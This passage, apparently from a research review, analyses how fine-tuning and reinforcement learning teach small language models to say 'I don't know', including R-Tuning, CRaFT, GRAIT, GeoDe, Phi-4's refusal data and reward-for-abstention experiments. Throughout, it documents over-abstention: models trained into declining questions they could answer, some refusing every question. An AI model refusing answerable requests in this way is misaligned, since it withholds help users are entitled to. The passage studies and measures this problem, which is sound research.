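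The unfamiliar format probably explains much of this, because the model did not decline everything when the format was familiar. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, which is also multiple choice. Its correct answers fell only from 80.6% to 79.4%, while its errors fell from 19.5% to 16.2%.

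Gao and colleagues did not test a large model on these questions, so it is unclear how close 18% wrong on Natural Questions is to a large model's rate. The re-test does show that R-Tuning can greatly reduce the errors of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, usually because the model declines the questions it is weaker on more often than those it is stronger on. But the model also gives far fewer correct answers.

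### Why a model declines questions it could answer

The simplest explanation for over-abstention is label noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts. If R-Tuning samples only one answer, there is a 40% chance that it is wrong and the training target becomes "I don't know", which teaches the model to decline a question it usually gets right. The opposite error occurs when a lucky guess causes a question the model doesn't know to be labeled as known.

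*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of noise, which is that a model may know the answer but give it in a form the grader rejects. Sampling several answers makes the labels more reliable, but R-Tuning still has to label each question as known or unknown, even though many are only partly known.

A second explanation involves hidden states, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it reads a question. Questions with similar hidden states tend to produce similar responses. Zhu and colleagues compared the hidden states of known and unknown questions and found many close matches. If one question in a matching pair is labeled with its answer and the other with "I don't know", training pushes the model in opposite directions, which the researchers call a static conflict.

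Their theory for why this happens is that a small change in hidden state can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas the model's certainty changes more gradually. (Their proof treats the probability of the right answer as able to jump suddenly. In fact that probability changes smoothly, and only the model's top choice can jump.)

Such a conflict tends to make a model abstain, though it could just as easily make it answer too much. One likely reason is that all the unknown questions share a single response, while each known question has its own answer. Saying "I don't know" more often is therefore easier for the model to generalize than any one answer.

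*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Training on an example changes the model's parameters in a direction set by the example's gradient, which measures how each parameter affects the error on that example. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also makes the desired response to the other more likely.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how strongly each "I don't know" example would push Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to decline other unknown questions, and how strongly it would push them to decline known ones. The two effects had a correlation of 0.886, so training on an example that makes a model better at declining unknown questions also tends to make it decline known ones. They conclude that methods like theirs can reduce this over-abstention but not eliminate it.

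A third possible cause is that the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay the same. A question it couldn't answer at the start may become answerable, but its label is still "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this a dynamic conflict.

To measure it, they briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions it already answered reliably, which they call rehearsal training, and then re-tested it on the rest. Of the MMLU questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 50%, 69% improved. On TriviaQA, where they measured correctness by sampling ten answers, only about 12% of the questions it had answered correctly less than 50% of the time improved.

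The 69% is less striking than it sounds. On MMLU, any increase in the probability of the right option counts as an improvement, even from 10% to 11%, so most of these questions may still have been unknown. On TriviaQA, drawing another ten answers would raise some scores by chance. Changes in the model's knowledge may well contribute to over-abstention, but these figures don't show that they are a major cause, especially for questions without answer options.

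Finally, some correct answers disappear without any abstention. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA without "I don't know" labels, its correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 31.1% to 21.0% and its errors rose from 38.6% to 48.5%, while its abstention rate hardly changed. The prompt allowed the model to decline both before and after fine-tuning. Better "I don't know" labels would not fix this loss, because the fine-tuning itself either damaged the model's knowledge or changed its answers so that fewer of them matched the reference.

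### Whether better training examples help

CRaFT, a fix that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, filters the training examples. It removes unknown questions on which the model improved or held steady during rehearsal training, because their labels may soon be out of date. From the rest, it keeps the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. This widens the gap between the two groups, but it also leaves out questions the model answers confidently and wrongly, and those errors are among the ones that most need fixing.

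GRAIT uses gradients instead. It keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients are closest to the average for unknown questions, since training on those should affect the largest number of other unknown questions. It then gives more weight to examples that would make the model decline unknown questions without making it decline known ones.

Both papers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. The table shows Llama 3 8B after training on TriviaQA. CRaFT's original experiment trained all the model's parameters. The GRAIT experiment used LoRA, which takes less computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. It also reran R-Tuning and CRaFT with LoRA. "Prompt only" is the model without this training, instructed to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

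| Method | TriviaQA: correct, wrong | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Natural Questions: correct, wrong | Errors removed per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8%, 33.2% | 0.50 (random) | 40.3%, 59.7% | 1.5 (random) |
| Prompt only | 53.9%, 20.8% | 0.96 | 31.1%, 38.6% | 2.3 |
| R-Tuning, all parameters | 45.4%, 13.2% | 0.93 | 17.2%, 25.6% | 1.5 |
| CRaFT, all parameters | 43.5%, 10.9% | 0.96 | 19.0%, 27.5% | 1.5 |
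| R-Tuning, LoRA | 56.6%, 28.3% | 0.48 | 25.1%, 74.9% | errors rose |
| CRaFT, LoRA | 57.8%, 27.7% | 0.61 | 27.0%, 57.6% | 0.16 |
| GRAIT, LoRA | 55.3%, 18.3% | 1.3 | 21.9%, 38.8% | 1.1 |

CRaFT made little difference here. With full fine-tuning, CRaFT removed slightly more errors than R-Tuning on TriviaQA but also lost slightly more correct answers. Neither method removed more errors per correct answer lost than simply telling the model it could decline.

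Switching to LoRA had a much larger effect than switching from R-Tuning to CRaFT. It raised CRaFT's share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 43.5% to 57.8%, but more than doubled its errors. With LoRA, the R-Tuned model didn't decline any of the Natural Questions, even though 80% of its training examples had "I don't know" as the answer.

GRAIT did best on TriviaQA. Compared with R-Tuning under the same conditions, it cut errors by another 10 points and lost only 1.3 points of correct answers. It also made fewer errors and got more answers right than the model with only the prompt. But on Natural Questions, GRAIT did worse than random abstention. It made about as many errors as the model with only the prompt and got 9 points fewer right.

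On MMLU, the repairs, CRaFT and GRAIT, made over-abstention worse for Llama 3 8B. R-Tuning removed 11.5 points of errors and lost 2.9 points of correct answers, or 4.0 errors removed per correct answer lost. CRaFT removed 23.5 points and lost 13.5, a ratio of 1.7, and GRAIT removed 26.2 and lost 16.4, a ratio of 1.6. All three ratios are far above the random baseline of 0.50. The repairs removed more errors by making the model more cautious, and they lost nearly one correct answer for each additional error removed.

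GRAIT did better with Llama 2 7B on the same test. It removed 25.7 points of errors and lost 2.1 points of correct answers, both roughly twice the figures for R-Tuning. But although CRaFT and GRAIT are meant to reduce over-abstention, CRaFT kept fewer correct answers than R-Tuning in seven of eight comparisons across both models and four tests, and GRAIT kept fewer in all eight.

Both papers nevertheless report a clear improvement over R-Tuning, partly because of how they score it. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score works out as

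correct after − wrong after × (correct before / wrong before).

Random abstention scores zero, so the measure does show whether a model has learned anything about what it knows. But the penalty for an error depends on how good the model was before training. Llama 3 8B started with about twice as many correct as wrong answers on TriviaQA, so each error subtracts two points. With that penalty, CRaFT scores 21.5 and R-Tuning 18.8. If each error subtracts one point instead, CRaFT scores 32.6 and R-Tuning 32.2, both slightly below the untrained model's 33.6. GRAIT still scores higher, at 37.0.

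### Removing the gray zone

An and colleagues tried a different filter. They visualized the hidden states of known and unknown questions and found that the two groups overlapped in a middle region they call the gray zone. Their method, GeoDe, is designed to remove the questions in this zone before fine-tuning.

GeoDe first asks the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trains a probe, much like Kazei's, to predict from the hidden states which ones the model answered correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. GeoDe then applies the probe to the rest of the training set and keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. It labels each one by which side of the boundary it falls on, instead of by whether the model answered it correctly.

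An and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. To help identify the source of any improvement, they also tested a version that uses the probe's labels but keeps the questions near the boundary. Their answering score combines the share of known questions the model still gets right with the accuracy of its answers. Their abstention score combines the share of unknown questions the model declines with the accuracy of its abstentions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

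| Test | R-Tuning: answering, abstention | Probe labels only | Gray zone removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3, 71.6 | 78.8, 72.8 | 80.9, 73.7 |
| Natural Questions | 47.0, 78.1 | 51.6, 79.1 | 54.0, 78.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 69.9, 58.2 | 81.4, 53.4 | 81.9, 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6, 96.1 | 12.8, 96.1 | 18.4, 94.8 |

GeoDe raised the answering score on all four tests without changing the abstention score much, as one would expect if label noise were causing some of the over-abstention. But removing the gray zone explains only part of the improvement in answering. Using the probe's labels accounted for almost all of it on SciQ and about two thirds on Natural Questions.

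The results for Qwen3 8B were more mixed. GeoDe raised both scores slightly on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but lowered the answering score on SciQ from 86.5 to 81.8.

These scores can't be converted into the number of errors removed per correct answer lost. The answering score can rise because the model declines fewer known questions or because it gives fewer wrong answers, and the published figures don't separate the two. GeoDe may therefore have reduced over-abstention less than the scores suggest.

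GeoDe also depends on how much can be read from the model's hidden states. Kazei's probes worked far better on Llama 3.2 3B than on Qwen3-1.7B, so GeoDe may help some smaller models less. An and colleagues tested no models below 8 billion parameters. Discarding uncertain questions also deprives the model of practice on the ones where deciding whether to answer is hardest.

All of these repairs still use SFT, and none penalizes the model for a needless "I don't know". This is one reason researchers have also used R-Tuning as a first stage before reinforcement learning.

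### Abstaining within a response

R-Tuning's replacement version trains a model to decline whole questions, which makes little sense for a biography in which the model knows nine facts out of ten. Two related methods, Seal and HALT, let a model abstain partway through. Seal adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary, and training shifts probability towards this token when the model is uncertain about what comes next. HALT splits training responses into claims or reasoning steps and checks each one. It then removes the parts the model gets wrong or replaces them with a statement that the model is unsure from that point on.

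Both methods could avoid some over-abstention, because a model that lacks one fact can still give the user the rest of the answer. Measuring the trade-off would require counting correct and incorrect claims instead of questions, so their results are not directly comparable with R-Tuning's.

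## Phi-4: a released model of 14 billion parameters trained to refuse

R-Tuning and the methods derived from it were research experiments, but Microsoft used a similar idea in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model it released in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in an appendix called "Refusal to Hallucinate", where "refusal" means declining to answer a factual question.

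Without this training, Phi-4 almost never answered "I don't know". If a user asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. Microsoft taught the model its limits in the later stages of training, not during pretraining, when the aim was to store as much information in the model as possible.

### How Microsoft built the training data

Abdin and colleagues started with trivia questions from sources such as TriviaQA. They asked Phi-4 each question several times to estimate how often it answered correctly. As in R-Tuning, the labels come from the model's own errors.

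For each question, GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, a "bogus" variant of the question that nobody could answer, and a refusal to answer that variant. For the refusals, GPT-4o was instructed to imagine that it did not know the answer. It was still allowed to offer relevant information, so some of these refusals were probably more helpful than a bare "I don't know".

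GPT-4o might make a bogus question by changing a name, date or place. "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" could become "When did Edgar Greenwood cross the Atlantic Ocean?" The bogus question had to sound like serious trivia. Because the wording is nearly the same, Phi-4 has to base its refusal on its lack of knowledge about Edgar Greenwood.

The training examples for each question depended on how the base model, meaning Phi-4 before these later stages, had done on it:

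| Base model's answers | SFT target | DPO preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal |
| Usually correct | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal, refusal over wrong answer |
| Usually wrong | Refusal | Correct answer over refusal, refusal over wrong answer |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal over wrong answer |
| Bogus question | Refusal | – |

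The DPO preferences rank responses in the same order as a ternary reward, and they also discourage over-abstention. If Phi-4 got a question right on one attempt in four, SFT trained it to refuse, but DPO then trained it to prefer a correct answer to a refusal. Unlike a ternary reward, a ranking doesn't specify how much better one response is than another, so it sets no explicit confidence threshold for answering.

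Abdin and colleagues used only the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each response for DPO. They don't explain why, but the first few words usually show whether a response is an answer or a refusal, so this concentrates the training on that decision.

A possible drawback is that the answer may not appear in the first five tokens. If a correct and a wrong response both begin "The first person to cross", the correct one creates a preference for this opening over a refusal, and the wrong one creates the opposite preference. On questions that Phi-4 gets right only some of the time, the two preferences would largely cancel out.

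Training only the opening of the response might also have produced responses that start like a refusal but then answer the question, as Kazei saw when pushing Qwen3-1.7B towards abstention. Phi-4 was less likely to do this because it had already been trained on complete refusals during SFT.

The examples that taught abstention made up a small share of the training data. Phi-4 went through two stages of DPO, mainly for other purposes, such as improving its mathematics and the general quality of its responses. In the first stage, 3,000 of about 250,000 examples (1.2%) dealt with unknown facts or safety. In the second, about 44,000 of 842,000 (5.2%) did. These counts include the safety examples, so the share that taught abstention was smaller. The report gives no such figure for SFT.

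### Results on SimpleQA

Abdin and colleagues used SimpleQA to test the effect of this training. The benchmark includes a question about how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*.

Microsoft's report presents the shares in a chart, and OSS Report's *phi 4*, an unofficial and unsigned summary of the report, gives values for them. Questions not attempted rose from 3.2% in the base model to 81.1% in the final one, and wrong answers fell from 90% to 15.8%. That leaves 6.8% correct before and 3.1% after. These figures fit the report's description of the chart, but they are second-hand and should be treated with some caution.

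If they are right, Phi-4 now gets a smaller share of SimpleQA questions wrong than much larger models do. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 each initially got at least 28% wrong, but they also got at least 37% right, compared with 3% for Phi-4. At least on this test, abstention training closed the gap in wrong answers and slightly widened the gap in correct ones.

Phi-4 cut wrong answers by about 74 percentage points and correct answers by 3.7, so it removed 20 errors for each correct answer lost. This ratio is well above the 1 to 4 errors per correct answer typical of R-Tuning, but the base model gave about 13 wrong answers for every correct one, so abstaining at random would have achieved a ratio of 13. Phi-4 did about 1.5 times as well as that. Its refusals are somewhat better than chance at picking out the questions it would get wrong, but about five in six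 of the answers it still gives are wrong.

The Phi-4 base model scored higher on SimpleQA than Qwen2.5 14B, a rival of the same size that scored 5.4. Phi-4's score then fell to 3.7 after SFT and 3.0 in the final model. Phi-3, Microsoft's previous 14-billion-parameter model, scored 7.6. After pretraining, Phi-4 scored only 1.5 points lower than Phi-3 on TriviaQA, so the drop in its SimpleQA score comes mostly from post-training.

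### How the F1 score penalizes abstention

Abdin and colleagues blame the way SimpleQA combines its three grades into an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of two quantities, the share of all questions a model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Suppose a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right. The two shares are *C*/*N* and *C*/*A*, and their harmonic mean is

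F1 = 2 / (*N*/*C* + *A*/*C*) = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

The report illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that always guesses, getting 6% right and 94% wrong. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and refuses the other 94%. On 100 questions, it makes 91 fewer false statements than before, but its F1 falls from 12/200, or 6%, to 6/106, or 5.7% (the report gives 5.6%).

The table compares F1 with the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, for the hypothetical model and Phi-4. Phi-4's scores are calculated from the shares above.

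| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, before | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0 | −88 |
| Hypothetical, after | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7 | 0 |
| Phi-4, base | 6.8% | 90% | 3.2% | 6.9 | −83 |
| Phi-4, final | 3.1% | 15.8% | 81.1% | 5.2 | −13 |
| Abstains on everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

F1 does discourage some guesses, and the formula shows which ones. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator. It also adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right, or 2*p* on average when the chance of being right is *p*. The score therefore rises whenever 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so a model should answer if

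*p* > F1 / 2.

A model with an F1 of 40% raises its score by guessing only when it is more than 20% likely to be right. For a model with an F1 of 6%, the threshold is 3%. F1 therefore rewards guessing more in weaker models, which supports Microsoft's complaint that it is a poor measure at this level of accuracy. In the hypothetical case, the model would have got 3 of the 94 refused questions right, or 3.2%, which is just above the threshold, so refusing them lowered its score slightly. Scoring by correct answers minus wrong ones sets the threshold at 50% for every model.

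The published scores may not be F1 scores. The final model's shares imply an F1 of 5.2, but the report gives 3.0, which is almost exactly the share of questions it answered correctly. If the published number is accuracy, abstaining earns no credit. Either way, the final model scores lower than the base model.

### Is this better behavior?

Microsoft considers the final model better despite its lower score, because admitting ignorance is more useful and more responsible than making up answers. This is hard to dispute for obscure facts. A user who asked the base model a SimpleQA question had about a 7% chance of getting the right answer and no easy way to tell whether the answer was right. The change removed 20 errors for each correct answer lost, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good.

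However, the method looks better in the hypothetical case than in the real results. Half of the hypothetical model's remaining answers are correct, compared with about a sixth of Phi-4's. The hypothetical model also removes errors at nearly twice the rate of random abstention, while Phi-4 removes them at 1.5 times the random rate.

Abdin and colleagues suggest that some of the lost correct answers were only lucky guesses. This is plausible, because the base model seems to have been right a little under 5% of the time on the questions that the final model newly declined. Someone guessing a year from a 20-year range would be right about as often, so users lose very little when the model withholds such answers.

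But the model could also have learned a few of the facts well despite a low average. One could check by asking the base model each question several times, because it should repeat an answer it has learned but vary its answer when guessing. Microsoft did this for the trivia questions it used in training but reports no such check for SimpleQA.

A larger gap in the evidence is that SimpleQA can hardly detect over-abstention in a model this small. When a model gets 90% of the questions wrong, declining is nearly always the right choice. A model that abstained on everything would score 0 on correct minus wrong, well above Phi-4's −13. Excessive caution would lower scores on easier questions, which the base model often answered correctly, but the report gives no TriviaQA results from before and after the abstention training.

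Phi-4's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 82.8 after SFT to 84.8 in the final model. It was clearly not declining most questions in an unfamiliar format, which Llama 3.1 8B did on ARC-Challenge after R-Tuning. But the MMLU score is weak evidence of how Phi-4 handles questions that require a short answer from memory.

Phi-4 also sometimes makes up a biography when someone asks "Who is X?" and X is a plausible but invented name. This is surprising, because the bogus questions trained it to decline questions about people who don't exist. The training may not have carried over from trivia questions to open-ended requests. Abdin and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They attribute the problem to the model's size and expect a search engine to reduce factual hallucinations but not eliminate them.

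### Other released small models

Before Phi-4, Meta had described a similar refusal stage for its released model Llama 3. Microsoft's follow-up to Phi-4 focused instead on reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning is a version of Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, that works through problems step by step before answering. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning it on more than 1.4 million examples, mostly in mathematics, science and coding. The researchers favored problems that need several steps of reasoning over ones that test factual recall. The data included safety prompts from the original Phi-4, with responses written under guidelines that covered "Knowledge Scope" among many other topics. The account of the training data mentions no new set of questions chosen because Phi-4 couldn't answer them.

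A variant called Phi-4-reasoning-plus was then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on mathematics problems only. Correct answers received rewards between 0.5 and 1, and wrong answers between −1 and −0.5, before a small penalty for repetition. There was no separate reward for abstaining, so "I don't know" would presumably count as wrong.

An admission of ignorance could score lower than a wrong answer. To encourage longer reasoning, the reward for a wrong response rises with its length, from −1 for the shortest to −0.5 at about 3,700 tokens. A quick "I don't know" would therefore earn close to −1, while a long, mistaken solution would earn −0.5. This may have had little effect on factual questions, since the training contained none. But AbstentionBench found that extra reasoning training made two larger models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions, so this kind of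 training could undo some of what Phi-4 had learned.

Researchers continue to study the approach. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for example, examines fine-tuning on data that matches what a model already knows and includes refusals. It is unclear how many developers of released small models now use abstention training. Llama 3 and Phi-4 are two documented cases, both from 2024. Developers rarely describe all their training data, so a technical report that doesn't mention abstention training is weak evidence that there was none.

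## Granite 2B and Qwen3 4B: changing the reward for "I don't know"

Phi-4's DPO training only ranked correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, whereas a ternary reward needs a number for each. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) published an experiment that varied the reward for "I don't know" and kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers fixed. They used GRPO to train IBM's Granite-3.3-2B (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (4 billion).

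### What each reward asks for

The main test used MedMCQA, medical exam questions with four options each. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned a reward of +1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned *r*, which they set to −0.5, −0.25, 0 or 0.3. They trained on about 8,000 samples and tested on only about 100 questions.

A model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. On a four-option question, this translates into how many options the model has to rule out before a guess among the rest is worth making:

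| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Options to rule out before guessing |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | None (a blind guess ties with abstaining) |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | Two |
| 0 | 50% | Two (the guess ties with abstaining) |
| 0.3 | 65% | Three |

For example, Granite had to pick which of four syndromes is not associated with a type of adrenal tumor. It correctly linked two of them to the tumor, which left two candidates, then said it wasn't confident and abstained. It had a 50% chance of being right, so guessing was the better choice at either negative value of *r*, abstaining was better at 0.3, and the choice made no difference at 0.

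At *r* = −0.5, a model has no reason to abstain. A blind guess earns +1 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest, an average of −0.5, so a model can maximize its expected reward without ever saying "I don't know".

### What the two models learned

Granite went from never abstaining at the lowest reward to abstaining on every question at the highest. Qwen3-4B changed much less, reaching 41% abstention. The table shows the most informative settings. The shares of correct and wrong answers in the last row are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures.

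| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, *r* = 0 | 15% | 6% | 79% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Granite 2B, *r* = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | – | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, *r* = 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The baselines come from the untrained models, which also had the "I don't know" option. At *r* = 0, Granite did only slightly better than random abstention. At *r* = 0.3, it declined every question, so it necessarily matched the baseline exactly.

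Qwen3-4B abstained more selectively. Its correct answers and errors each fell by about 17 percentage points, whereas random abstention would have removed only 7 points of errors for the same loss of correct answers.

Granite's advantage over chance was small, and its size is very uncertain because there were so few test questions. If there were exactly 100, Granite answered 21 of them at *r* = 0 and got 15 right. A random choice of 21 questions would have included about 10 that the untrained model could answer, and would have included 15 or more about one time in 40. Granite had therefore probably learned something about which questions to answer.

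The two models also provide a small test of whether abstention can close the gap between a smaller model and a larger one. Granite at *r* = 0 answered 6% of the questions wrongly, compared with 27.3% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, which is twice its size. But Granite got only 15% right, compared with 65.4% for Qwen3-4B. Its errors fell mostly because it answered so few questions.

The USC researchers conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. This fits Qwen3-4B much better than Granite, which lost about two thirds of its correct answers at *r* = 0 and all of them at *r* = 0.3. They also conclude that larger models are more robust to the choice of reward, but they base this on only two models, which differ in much more than size.

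### Why the reward can act as a switch

The difference between the models may come from their accuracy before training. The untrained Granite was wrong slightly more often than right, so answering every question earned it about −0.05 points per question. Declining every question earns *r*. Answering everything was therefore better than declining everything when *r* was −0.5 or −0.25, but declining was slightly better at 0 and much better at 0.3.

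Before training, Qwen3-4B earned about 0.38 points per question without counting any abstentions, more than the 0.3 it could earn by abstaining on every question at the highest abstention reward tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model would keep answering if abstaining on everything earned more than its starting behavior.

A model that could judge each question separately could avoid both extremes. At *r* = 0, Granite was right on 71% of the questions it answered, which is above the 65% threshold for *r* = 0.3. Answering the same questions at *r* = 0.3 and abstaining on the rest would have earned it 0.33 points per question, slightly more than the 0.30 for total abstention, but the test is too small for that difference to mean much.

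*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training can stop a model from answering questions it knows. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering fell from about 100% to below 1% on 500 new questions of the kind it usually got right. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it still got 94% to 97% right.

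They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had therefore made it abstain on the easy ones too. Something similar may have happened to Granite, although Che and colleagues didn't test for this and used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO can add to the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, abstentions are always reinforced in a group where every other response is wrong.

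*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports an equally sharp change in Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics. Before training, the model correctly solved about 70% of the problems it answered. This accuracy determines the break-even incentive, at which answering and abstaining earn the same average reward. When the incentive to abstain was below break-even, the trained model declined 1% to 3% of the problems. At four times break-even, it declined at least 99%, including problems it had always solved before.

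In other experiments, changing the reward for abstaining barely moved the share of questions the models answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained models using different rewards with TruthRL, another method that uses a ternary reward. Their study used three open models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

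Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to teach a single model to follow several confidence thresholds. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, with prompts that stated a required confidence of 60%, 75% or 90%. In one version, the penalty for an error depended on the stated threshold. In another, the penalty always corresponded to 75%, whatever the prompt stated.

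Matching the penalty to the prompt gave a better score in two of three training runs and a worse one in the third, so the comparison was inconclusive. With or without this matching, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about two percentage points when the prompt raised the required confidence from 65% to 85%.

The training made Qwen3-14B more cautious overall. With the matched penalty, its correct answers fell from about 45% to 22% and its wrong answers from 34% to 6%. That is 1.2 errors removed per correct answer lost, compared with 0.75 for the random baseline. A separately trained checker that decided whether to show an unmodified Qwen3-14B's answers did better on both measures, with about 26% correct and 4% wrong.

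Earlier runs by Terven and colleagues included two models with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. They were tested on TriviaQA with a score that penalized errors and gave 0 for declining every question. The versions trained with a penalty scored −0.004 and −0.034, while those trained without one scored about −0.14 and −0.37. The penalty prevented much of the guessing that lowered the score, but neither model scored higher than one that always abstains.

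These results suggest that adjusting *r* is a poor way to control how often a small model abstains. The formula gives the threshold that would earn the most reward, but training may leave the model near its starting behavior or push it past that threshold. Someone choosing *r* for a new model would need to compare the threshold with the model's average accuracy first, then measure how training changed its behavior.

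### When a model never tries abstaining

The USC researchers also trained the models on the Hendrycks MATH benchmark, which consists of competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. The reward for abstaining had little effect here because the models almost never said "I don't know" during training.

On MedMCQA, "I don't know" was one of five lettered options, so a model would sometimes choose it. On an open-ended problem, a model has to write the phrase instead of a solution, and instruction-tuned models rarely do this unprompted. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model generates, so the reward for abstaining, *r*, has no effect when none of the responses abstain. For example, if the model writes four solutions to a problem, one right and three wrong, their rewards are +1, −1, −1 and −1 whether *r* is −0.5 or 0.3.

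Terven and colleagues show that raising the penalty for errors doesn't help either. In their scheme, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, where *t* is the confidence threshold. With *t* = 0.6, the correct solution among the same four earns 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6, so the average is −0.35. Subtracting the average leaves 0.75 for the correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one.

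With *t* = 0.9, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9 and the average is −0.65, which again leaves 0.75 and −0.25. A higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. A cautious model therefore gets the same training signal as a reckless one. The two signals differ only if at least one response in the group is an abstention.

Such groups can be very rare. If a model abstains once in 10,000 responses, a group of eight will contain an abstention on fewer than one in 1,000 problems. Training for longer is an inefficient fix, especially since the same training makes the model better at producing answers.

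*Mem-π* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in training a memory system for AI agents, where the system can decline to generate a memory. In the standard version, an earlier training stage had set the probability of abstaining to about 50%, and the abstention rate settled within about 100 steps. When the abstention token instead started with a probability near zero, the rate climbed slowly to about 21% and never reached the standard version's level.

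The USC researchers likewise used SFT to teach abstention before reinforcement learning. They labeled training problems "I don't know" either at random or, following R-Tuning, because the model had got them wrong. Random labels don't depend on what the model can solve, so the model can only learn from them that abstaining is a possible response, and it has to learn when to abstain during GRPO. Labels based on the model's errors also give it a first estimate of when to abstain.

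The researchers report that SFT partly solved the problem. In one of their examples, after training with random labels, Granite calculated the maximum of an algebraic expression as 3/8 instead of 1/2, then wrote that it was unsure whether its reasoning was correct and declined to answer. In another, after training with error-based labels, it counted 27 points in a geometry problem instead of 30 and again declined to answer.

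In both cases, abstaining prevented an error, but the model stated its wrong result before declining. A grader that reads only the final answer counts this as an abstention, but a user could still accept the wrong number. Both examples were chosen because abstaining helped, so they don't show how often Granite declined after solving a problem correctly.

### Raising the penalty for errors instead

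*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) took the opposite approach with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of λ sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold that *r* = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1) gives on the USC scale.

They first tested whether stating a penalty in the prompt would make models abstain. They told 11 larger models, released in 2024 and 2025, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. None of the models ever abstained on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical questions. Some did abstain more on harder material, such as graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%.

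The training experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model has to work out which from their statements. With 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing, the results are much less noisy than the USC study's. The table combines several of the paper's results, and some of the shares are calculated from its scores.

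| Penalty | Confidence threshold | Equivalent *r* | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1 | 85% | 14.5% | About 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 77.5% | 3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.67 | 66% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.82 | About 60% | Under 1% | About 40% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

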